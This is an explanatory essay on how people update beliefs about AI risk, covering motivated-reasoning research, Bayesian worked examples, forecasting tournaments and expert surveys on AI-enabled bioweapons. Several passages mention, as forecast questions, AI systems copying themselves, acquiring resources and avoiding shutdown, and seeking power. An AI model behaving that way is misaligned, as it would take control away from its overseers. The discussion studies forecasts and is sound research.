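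The partisan gap was large, but the claim about numeracy depends on the extra 20 points, which have a margin of error of 16. The true difference could easily have been small, and later studies mostly failed to find it. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counts six failed replications, three mixed results and one success, in Australia. It classes *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) as mixed. Defenders of the original finding disputed some of the failures. For example, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's research website, questioned whether an early one was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters argued that a fair test needed a large, representative sample of Americans.

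Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a representative panel of 2,355 Americans, after one of the original researchers confirmed that it was suitable. They tested five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation. People were 9.3 points more likely to read a table correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount whether or not it did. On gun control, the pattern was, if anything, the reverse of the original. Political fit changed accuracy by 19 points among less numerate people and 2 points among more numerate people, though this gap was not statistically significant.

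Even the basic partisan gap does not appear in every study. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) showed 1,114 people tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in how well they read the tables. Across a range of controversial scientific issues, McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found that better reasoners generally held more pro-science beliefs, with very little sign of motivated reasoning.

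Risk modellers therefore have little reason to expect numerate readers to be especially stubborn. They should probably worry more about whether views on AI risk become a sign of political loyalty. Kahan and colleagues think this happens with very few factual questions. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics work, for example, and can mostly follow the evidence on such questions.

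### The search for backlash

Backlash means moving away from the conclusion the evidence supports. If it were common, publishing a high estimate of AI risk could make sceptics more sceptical. In a famous 2005 experiment, the political scientists Nyhan and Reifler corrected the belief that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq, and found that conservatives believed it more strongly afterwards. When they tried again in 2006, conservatives moved toward the truth. *Processing political misinformation*, which recounts this history, also reports two newer experiments with no backlash, in which people's belief in false claims stayed lower after a correction than before it.

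Climate research has produced other cases. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* describes one in which Republicans became less supportive of climate policy after reading about the health effects of climate change. But researchers do not always find such effects, and *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* discusses why some may not be real. Many studies measured belief with a single question, which is a noisy measure, and some of the results may be demand effects. An analyst who examines many subgroups with a noisy measure will also find some that moved the wrong way by chance.

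The capital punishment experiment appeared to show backlash on both sides. Guess and Coppock repeated it online, giving 118 people the same mixed evidence, and got nearly the same pattern as in 1979. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points in favour and opponents 3.1 points against. These figures are people's own accounts of how they changed, and a supporter who says the evidence made her more favourable may simply be telling the researcher which side she is on. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarisation in reported changes. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's stated opinions before and after the evidence has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that some people become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

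The 1979 experiment also had no control group. Everyone read one study for each side, so nobody could measure the effect of either study alone. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned other participants to receive different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. Supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they received.

In the mixed-evidence group, each camp still rated the unwelcome study as worse. Evidently, people can criticize a study and still learn from it. An official who criticizes an AI risk model may therefore have moved further toward its estimate than her comments suggest, so researchers have reason to measure beliefs as well as opinions of the model.

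Opposed groups can move in the same direction, which political scientists call parallel updating, and still disagree as much as before. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and another at 0.5%. Both see evidence that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, their estimates rise to 50% and 2%. The first person's odds are still about 50 times the second's, but the gap in percentage points has grown from 19.5 to 48. A journalist could report this as polarisation, although both people learned the same amount.

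A number that lies between two people's estimates ought to bring them closer together. If people who start at 20% and 0.5% each move a quarter of the way to a figure of 10%, they end at 17.5% and about 2.9%. They have moved in opposite directions, but neither has shown backlash, because both moved toward the figure. The narrowing may be slight, and the AI forecasters who gave 0.1% and 25% remained far apart even after debating. Even so, a persistent gap is poor evidence that nobody learned anything.

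### How honest readers can disagree about a study

People who rate a study by whether they like its result may be biased, but they may also have good reason to doubt a result that conflicts with what they already believe. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people examine arguments against their beliefs for longer, try harder to refute them and judge them weaker. People can do much the same thing when they have no stake in the answer. For example, a sensible cook checks her kitchen scale if it shows that a cup of flour weighs nine kilograms.

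In a hypothetical example, Ana and Ben read a report concluding that a new AI system makes ransomware much more damaging. Before reading it, Ana thought this was 80% likely and Ben thought it was 5% likely. Neither knows the research group, and both think it is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful group's conclusions would be right 90% of the time, and a careless group's half the time.

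| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the claim is true, before | 80% | 5% |
| Chance that the claim is true, after | 90% | 11% |
| Chance that the group is careful, before | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the group is careful, after | 60% | 22% |

Ben expects a careful group to reach this conclusion only 14% of the time (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) and a careless one to reach it 50% of the time. He therefore puts the chance that the group is careful at 22%, or 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.50). Ana expects a careful group to reach the conclusion 74% of the time, so the report improves her opinion of the group.

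Ana and Ben began with the same view of the researchers and ended with opposite ones, as the students did with the two death penalty studies. Both became more confident that the claim was true, as Guess and Coppock's participants did when they saw evidence for one side. Neither Ana nor Ben wanted a particular answer. Honest reasoning from different priors therefore produces the same pattern that many people take as a sign of motivated reasoning. The identification problem is that a researcher can see the distrust but cannot tell which process caused it.

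Honest readers can change their estimates in opposite directions after reading the same report. Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is a 10% chance that AI risk is high. A safety organisation then publishes a report concluding that the risk is high, based only on simulated experts. Ana thinks the organisation would publish such a report 80% of the time if the risk were high and 20% of the time if it were low, so she raises her estimate to 31%. Ben thinks that if the risk were high, the organisation would probably have found stronger evidence and published that instead. He puts the chance of such a weak report at 30% if the risk is high and 60% if it is low, so he lowers his estimate to 5%. Ben has followed Bayes' rule, although his response looks like backlash. He may be wrong about the organisation, in which case the remedy would be evidence about how it chooses what to publish.

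The same ambiguity affects the numeracy experiment. Someone who expects a gun ban to reduce crime has reason to check a table carefully if it seems to show otherwise. Stagnaro and colleagues cite earlier work by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand to suggest that numerate people may defer more to their prior beliefs, rather than to their political identity. One of Kahan and colleagues' results fits this kind of explanation. Whatever their politics, people were about 26 points better at reading the gun table when it showed that the ban increased crime. The researchers had not predicted this, and suggest that many people across the political spectrum expected the ban to fail.

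Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate motivated reasoning from reasonable distrust by also measuring what people already believed about each policy's effects. People were 6 points more likely to read a table correctly if it matched that belief. After accounting for this, they were still 8 points more likely to read it correctly if it fit their politics, down only slightly from 9.3. That points to some motivated reasoning, but part of the 8 points could come from prior beliefs that the survey questions missed.

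### Messages that carry no information

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) avoids this problem by tailoring the evidence to each person's prior. Thaler asked 987 Americans questions with numerical answers, several of them politically charged. For one question, he told them that the murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Obama's presidency. Participants gave a number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below.

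A computer then randomly chose either a source that always told the truth or one that always lied, and showed the participant a message from that source. The message said only that the answer was greater than her guess, or that it was less. She then estimated the chance that the message came from the truthful source.

A participant who guessed 50 has said there is a 50% chance that the answer is greater than 50. She should therefore expect both the truthful source and the lying source to say "greater" half the time. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message should not change her view of the source. If Republicans trust "greater" more and Democrats trust "less" more, their different priors cannot explain the difference, because each message is relative to the reader's own prior.

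On average, people rated a message that suited their party 9 points more likely to be true than one that did not. They did this even though accurate answers improved their chance of winning $10. The effect appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was larger among strong partisans. Trust in messages about neutral matters, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Thaler found the same effect in a new sample a year later.

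Half the participants could also revise their original guess. They followed the message more often when it suited their party, but this difference disappeared once Thaler accounted for how much they trusted it. Motive seems to have changed their beliefs by changing which messages they trusted.

The design relies on people reporting their priors correctly. If someone's beliefs on reflection are more partisan than her first guess, they give her a reason to think a message that suits her party is more likely to be true. Thaler found no sign that people thought longer about welcome messages, but he cannot fully rule out this explanation.

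He models motive as an extra piece of evidence that the person adds without noticing:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio) + motive

This lets us compare the strength of motive with the strength of evidence. Average trust was roughly 62% for welcome messages and 53% for unwelcome ones, so the odds differed by a factor of about 1.45. If we split that factor evenly, motive multiplied the odds by about 1.2 for a welcome message and divided them by 1.2 for an unwelcome one. Suppose the same held for the legislator who should have moved from 2% to 7.5% after the expert panel's warning. She would instead move to about 6.4% if the warning were unwelcome and 8.9% if it were welcome. A motive of this size would slow her learning only a little, but someone whose livelihood is at stake could have a much stronger one.

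### Developers and safety organisations

Suppose a risk model estimates the expected loss from a company's next AI system at $500m a year. An engineer at the company calls the method unsound, while a researcher at a safety organisation calls it careful. If motive explains their reactions, the engineer is protecting her shares and her opinion of her own work, and the researcher favours the high estimate because her job matters more if the danger is serious. In that case, they would have held the opposite opinions of the method if it had produced an estimate of $5m.

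Reasonable distrust also predicts some swapping of opinions, for the same reason that Ben thought less of the ransomware report. But it predicts that each person's reaction will depend on what she knows. The engineer may know of unpublished safeguards, and the researcher may have studied incidents that the engineer has not. People also choose employers partly based on what they already believe. Someone who thought AI extremely dangerous might never have joined the company, so a difference in belief between the two workforces does not show that either is reasoning from self-interest.

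The two accounts differ more clearly on what would change the engineer's mind. If she distrusts the modellers because they have no track record, she should take their next estimate more seriously after several of their shorter-term predictions come true. If she is protecting her interests, she will probably find a new objection. Researchers could also ask both people to judge the method before they see the result. The engineer could still reasonably lower her opinion of the method after a surprising result, but she would need to explain why she now objected to an assumption she had just accepted.

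Thaler's design would give a more direct test, but it requires questions with answers that researchers can check, which rules out asking about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Researchers could instead ask what share of tasks a particular AI system completed in a published hacking test, then tell each person that the answer was higher or lower than their guess. If developers' employees trusted the "lower" message more and safety researchers trusted the "higher" message more, motivated reasoning would be the likely explanation.

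People with a professional stake in a question can still learn from evidence about it. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, studied 1,096 psychologists, whose own field was being tested, and found that they changed their beliefs substantially, but less than they should have. The shortfall alone does not show motivated reasoning, because how much they should have changed their beliefs depends on how much trust the replications deserved.

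Both accounts suggest that the engineer would be more receptive to a high estimate from another developer. It would be harder to dismiss as an attack by outsiders, and it would be better evidence, because developers have reason not to publish such figures. If a developer would publish a high estimate 40% of the time when the risk is high and 5% of the time when it is low, the likelihood ratio is 8, twice that of the safety organisation's report as Ana saw it. Evidence from politics on whether unlikely sources are more persuasive is mixed. The political scientist Berinsky found that Republicans who debunked rumours about health care reform were especially persuasive, but *Processing political misinformation* reported that the source of a correction mattered less in its experiments than the researchers had expected.

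## Experts and forecasters in structured debate

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has brought together people who disagree about AI risk to debate it for weeks or months, and recorded whether their estimates changed. These projects are more directly relevant to the question than the experiments on gun control and capital punishment because they were about AI. The participants also had far more time than survey respondents, and most had either specialist knowledge or a strong forecasting record.

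### The 2022 tournament

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate or related dangers, and 80 were superforecasters. They answered 59 questions about threats to humanity, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams made up entirely of experts or entirely of superforecasters. The organisers next merged expert teams with superforecaster teams, so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each merged team read another team's forecasts and reasons and could revise its own.

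The organisers paid participants for persuading others with their arguments, for accurately forecasting nearer events, and for accurately predicting what other participants would say. The last method, called reciprocal scoring, rewards a superforecaster for working out how the experts think. The organisers could not rely on paying for accuracy alone, because no one could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

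At the end of the debate, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. If each had trusted the other's judgment as much as its own, both should have ended at about 1%, the midpoint in log-odds.

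The groups did not disagree much about how quickly AI would improve. Experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts of AI systems' scores on three benchmarks in 2030, according to a passage from the tournament report that Scott Alexander quoted on his blog Astral Codex Ten in July 2023. In a later survey, the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as a person across most intellectual work) would exist by 2070. Their median for extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the experts' figure. Much of the disagreement could therefore have remained even if the superforecasters had fully accepted a timeline forecast.

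Karger and colleagues say the lack of movement would be puzzling if the participants were ideal Bayesians. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when their forecasts could not soon be proved wrong. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The difference between near and distant forecasts fits motivated reasoning, but it could also reflect a sincere belief that the danger begins only when AI becomes much more capable, which would give participants no reason to make unusual forecasts about the next few years.

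*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the participants who were best and worst at predicting other people's forecasts. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper infers that the people who best understood their opponents' arguments were plausibly the less worried ones. A simpler explanation is that most participants gave low estimates, so a person who assumed that everyone else thought as she did would have predicted their forecasts well if her own estimate was low and badly if it was high.

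The debate about AI may also have been too superficial to persuade anyone. Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He saw only some of the participants, but noticed none with substantial expertise in machine learning. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 questions, which left little time for the ones he thought mattered most. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought that AI could not understand causality. The tournament ended just before the release of ChatGPT, so he had less evidence than he would have had a few months later.

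After reading the results, Alexander lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%. This is a learning weight, relative to the experts' 3%, of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 in percentage points, or 0.14 to 0.24 in log-odds. He wrote that he was inclined to defer to the forecasters when he thought of them as experts with good records, but less so after hearing their arguments, which he considered poor. One blogger's account of his own reasoning is weak evidence, but it shows how publishing the reasons behind a number can reduce its effect.

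### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and only one subject, using an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the recruitment of 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. The concerned participants were recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and through the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common.

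For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year.

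| | Start | End | Gap closed, percentage points | Gap closed, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% | under 0.1% | 3% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% | 20% | 5% |

The last two columns assume that each group was shown the other group's starting median. The concerned group seems to account for nearly all the movement in percentage points, but in log-odds both groups moved very little and by similar amounts. The concerned group's odds were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end.

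Even this overstates the debate's effect. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public had begun giving AI risk after GPT-4's release in March 2023. With no control group, the researchers could not tell how much the estimates would have changed without the debate. They had also chosen participants who disagreed strongly and who probably have firmer priors than most experts.

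Rosenberg and colleagues examined whether the participants disagreed because they had not properly engaged with each other, expected different things to happen by 2030, expected different things in the long run, or saw the world differently in ways that went beyond AI.

The researchers found moderate evidence against poor engagement. Participants had spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But their understanding may have had gaps. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the concerned group began its account of its own position with the claim that avoiding extinction required many things to go right. The sceptics left this claim out of their summary of that position.

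### What a crux is worth

The researchers looked for cruxes to test whether the groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. They asked participants to propose questions that would mostly have an answer by 2030, and to say how likely each answer was and how it would change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

Rosenberg and colleagues rank these questions by value of information, meaning how much a person should expect the answer to change her belief. One standard way to calculate this starts from a measure of uncertainty in bits:

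uncertainty(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A person's uncertainty about a catastrophe is 1 when she puts its probability at 50% and 0 when she is certain whether it will happen. The value of a question is her current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty she expects to have once she knows the answer. Knowing whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all her uncertainty, so the value of any other question can be expressed as a share of the value of knowing that.

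The first four rows below show the probabilities Rosenberg and colleagues use to illustrate a useful crux for each side. The other rows show the results of applying the formula.

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the crux event happens | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
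| Uncertainty now | 0.811 bits | 0.081 bits |
| Expected uncertainty afterwards | 0.769 bits | 0.073 bits |
| Share of the oracle's value | 5% | 9% |

For at least half the people in each group, the researchers found a question worth 5–10% as much as the oracle. The concerned participant in the table would cut her estimate by three quarters if the event happened. The question's value is still low because she thinks the event probably will not happen, and she would hardly change her estimate if it didn't.

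A question can also be important but have no value as a crux. The Forecasting Research Institute's guide to its data gives the example of Eve, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. She thinks there is a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030, but her 3% would stay the same whether or not it happened. Showing Eve a cyber risk model might therefore change her view of cybercrime without changing her view of catastrophe.

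The two groups' best cruxes mostly differed. The concerned group cared about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and how research on it would go. The sceptics cared about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were weak cruxes for both groups. A single model output is therefore unlikely to address what matters most to everyone in a mixed audience.

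One of the few questions that mattered to both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Of the questions considered, this one was expected to do the most to bring the two sides together. The researchers compared each concerned participant with each sceptic, and for the median pair, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

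Why so little? A person who reasons consistently cannot expect her own estimate to rise or fall on average. If she did, she should change it now. Suppose two people also agree on how likely a finding is, and the concerned one would remain the more worried whatever the answer. Their expected gap afterwards is then exactly the same as their gap today. It can shrink in expectation only if they disagree about how likely the finding is. An invented pair shows the effect:

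| | Concerned participant | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| Chance that testers find the dangerous abilities | 30% | 20% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 39% | 3% | 36 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do not | 19% | 0.5% | 18.5 points |

If the chance of the finding is 25%, the average of their two estimates, the expected gap is 0.25 × 36 + 0.75 × 18.5, or about 22.9 points, which is 5% less than 24. A question could narrow the gap much more only if the pair disagreed strongly about what testers will find in the next few years. Experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in the 2022 tournament, so such questions were bound to be scarce. The institute also points out that if one question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the two people would probably disagree less already.

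The 5% is an average over answers that could each change the gap a great deal, so it does not show that evidence could not move these people. In the invented example, a reassuring result narrows the gap by nearly a quarter. An alarming result widens it by half, even though the sceptic's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe triples.

### The long run and the habit of mind

The groups agreed much more about the distant future than about this century. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely a wider set of disasters was over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

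The concerned participants and the sceptics differed mainly over timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. A 30% risk spread evenly over a thousand years is about 3.5% per century, so a risk model that stopped at 2100 would leave out most of what worried the sceptics. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

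Many of the sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One wrote that policy should treat a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying the same as a 25% chance, since both were far too high. She could evidently have moved a long way toward the concerned group's estimate without changing her view of what governments should do. The researchers did not measure support for particular safety measures.

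The researchers found that the two groups' forecasts rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and expected that something more intelligent than humans would also be dangerous. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for predicting the future.

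This distrust is reasonable because each extra step lowers the chance that the whole argument holds, just as it lowers an attack's chance of success. But the concerned group's remark about how many things must go right applies the same arithmetic to survival. If survival needs five successes that are each 80% likely, the chance of survival is 33% and the chance of catastrophe is 67%. Both sides could accept every multiplication and still reach very different estimates, because they disagree about which outcome needs the long chain. A risk model that multiplies the probabilities of an attacker's steps assumes, as the sceptics do, that the harmful outcome needs it. That seems right for a cyberattack, where the attacker has to get through each step, but some concerned readers would reject the assumption for catastrophe before looking at any numbers.

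People who commented on the institute's summary argued over whether a preference for long arguments was a fault. One suggested that the concerned group's position required them, because anybody who predicts a break with history has to explain why history will not repeat itself. Another agreed but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever makes them. He thought that an argument's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records was a strong sign that it was not good enough.

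Rosenberg, Karger and six colleagues published a peer-reviewed article on this line of work, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. Its subtitle refers to the limits of adversarial collaboration.

### A short reading instead of a long debate

Ordinary AI researchers might be easier to persuade than superforecasters and committed safety experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning. Most invitees had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Respondents used a five-point scale, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, to rate nine statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" and "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

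A computer then assigned each participant one of four short readings. One was an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, about the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals. Another was a warning by computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies. The third came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, did not mention extinction and served as the baseline. Afterwards, the participants rated the nine statements again.

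Participants' answers shifted slightly toward concern, but the change was not statistically significant, and the different texts had similar effects. Field suggests that people firmly see AI as either a tool that its users control or an agent that they may not be able to control. The experiment was too small to support that explanation, or to show that the texts had no effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if they dropped out evenly. A comparison of two groups of that size would probably miss any effect smaller than 0.85 standard deviations, which is a full point on the five-point scale for the statement that risks are overstated. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would help, but if those had a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones, the comparison would still probably miss effects smaller than 0.6 standard deviations.

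The sample may also be unrepresentative. Field estimates that 10% of the people he invited took part, and those who care about AI safety may have been more likely to accept. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship he belonged to.

Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety research tended to be less worried, and inferred that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity. For example, the better people knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain resources), the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in those answers. Worried people are also more likely to read about safety in the first place.

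Before the reading, 43% of participants agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both, so some participants who thought the risks were overstated still wanted researchers to take them seriously.

One participant said that the readings contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Two others objected to predictions that extended a trend line. These complaints resemble the sceptics' distrust of theory in the 2023 collaboration, and suggest that adding extrapolated numbers would not reassure everyone.

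### Why so little changed

Weak evidence probably explains much of the result. Discussion rarely produces new facts, and committed experts and sceptics had often heard the other side's main arguments before, so their estimates probably already reflected them. The sceptics in the 2023 project said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds where theory had not. Half of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to events outside the debate. However, it is easy to say that one would follow the facts, and people may be wrong about how they would respond to future evidence.

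Both groups gave very little weight to each other's estimates, although those estimates were also evidence. A sceptic could justify this by saying that people who choose to work on AI risk were worried to begin with, and an expert could say that superforecasters earned their records on short-range questions about politics and economics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups in the 2022 tournament performed about equally well on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, so short-range accuracy does not settle which group should defer to the other.

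Social influence could explain why people listened to their own side more than to the other. In both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether the participant's peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think people are more likely to take a peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new information than to follow their peers to avoid standing out. If that is right, a risk model could have a large effect by persuading a few people whom others trust, even if it changed few minds directly. An experiment that shows numbers to isolated individuals would miss this effect.

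Motive is harder to assess, because neither project tested for it directly. One commenter on the institute's summary argued that motive should affect the concerned group more, since people who work on AI safety are among the most important in history if they are right, while superforecasters lose little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. But superforecasters have a reputation for calm judgment to protect, and the concerned group's median moved further against its supposed interest. The difference in worldview seems to explain the gap better than motive does, because it accounts for which arguments each side found convincing and for their agreement about the very long run. Motive may still have helped the gap persist.

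None of these people saw the full output of a risk model. The forecasters saw arguments and one another's estimates, and Field's participants read a few pages of prose. A table of scenarios, ranges and safeguards would have shown both sides what a safety measure might achieve, but it would also have been another of the long chains of reasoning that sceptics already distrusted. It would probably have persuaded them most where its inputs came from tests of real AI systems, the evidence they had asked for.

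## Experts when new measurements arrive

Sceptics in the 2023 collaboration asked for real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Testers have published many results since then, and a few research groups have asked experts for forecasts before and after the experts saw some of these results. A result may lead an expert to expect powerful AI sooner, to think a catastrophe more likely, or to favour stricter rules, and any of these views can change without the others. For example, an expert may decide that AI will take over programming two years earlier than she had thought and still consider it harmless.

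### A promise to update

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, might help people make biological weapons. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. It asked them to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how that chance would change if AI reached various levels of ability, and if companies and governments adopted certain safeguards.

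| Condition | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were protection against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules), a requirement to keep the most advanced models proprietary, and a legal duty on sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Going by the experts' median estimates, these would remove about nine tenths of the AI-added risk shown in the third row. The experts did not say whether they supported the safeguards.

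The 1.5% is a conditional probability, and giving one amounts to a promise. An expert who says 1.5% commits herself to raising her estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% if she learns that AI has passed the test and learns nothing else that matters. Her odds would rise about fivefold, so she has said in advance that the news would have a likelihood ratio of 5. Her two figures also have to fit together:

baseline risk = P(AI passes) × risk if it passes + P(AI does not pass) × risk if it does not

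If one person gave both medians, she could not have put the chance of a pass above 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. The experts did think an early pass was unlikely, and most did not expect one until after 2030.

AI reached that level within months of the survey. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top virologists on the test, which asks how to fix failing virology experiments. The comparison dates from April 2025, about a year before the date supposed in the question. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* reported that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all outperforming human experts on the test.

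Perrigo (2025) wrote in *TIME*'s *In the Loop* column that human-caused pandemics could now be five times more likely than a year earlier, according to top experts. This assumes the experts raised their estimates as they had said they would, but the institute's summary reports no second survey of the same people to check.

An expert could have good reasons for breaking this promise. If she expected AI to pass the test in 2032, she may have assumed that it would by then have many other abilities that o3 lacked. An early pass might also persuade her that the test was easier than she had thought, much as Ben thought less of the researchers whose ransomware report surprised him. Researchers could distinguish these reasons from mere reluctance only by asking her again and having her explain her answer. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes another set of promises that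 could be checked this way. In that pilot, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how fast AI would progress and how that would affect society, given several hypothetical test results.

### A laboratory trial

The closest thing to a direct check is a later survey about a different measurement. For that measurement, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three main tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus used in laboratories. A randomly chosen group could use only the internet, and the rest could also use LLMs, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. Only 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the LLM group completed all three tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant.

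*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports forecasts of these results by 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group to succeed. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

The forecasters had also estimated the risk that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

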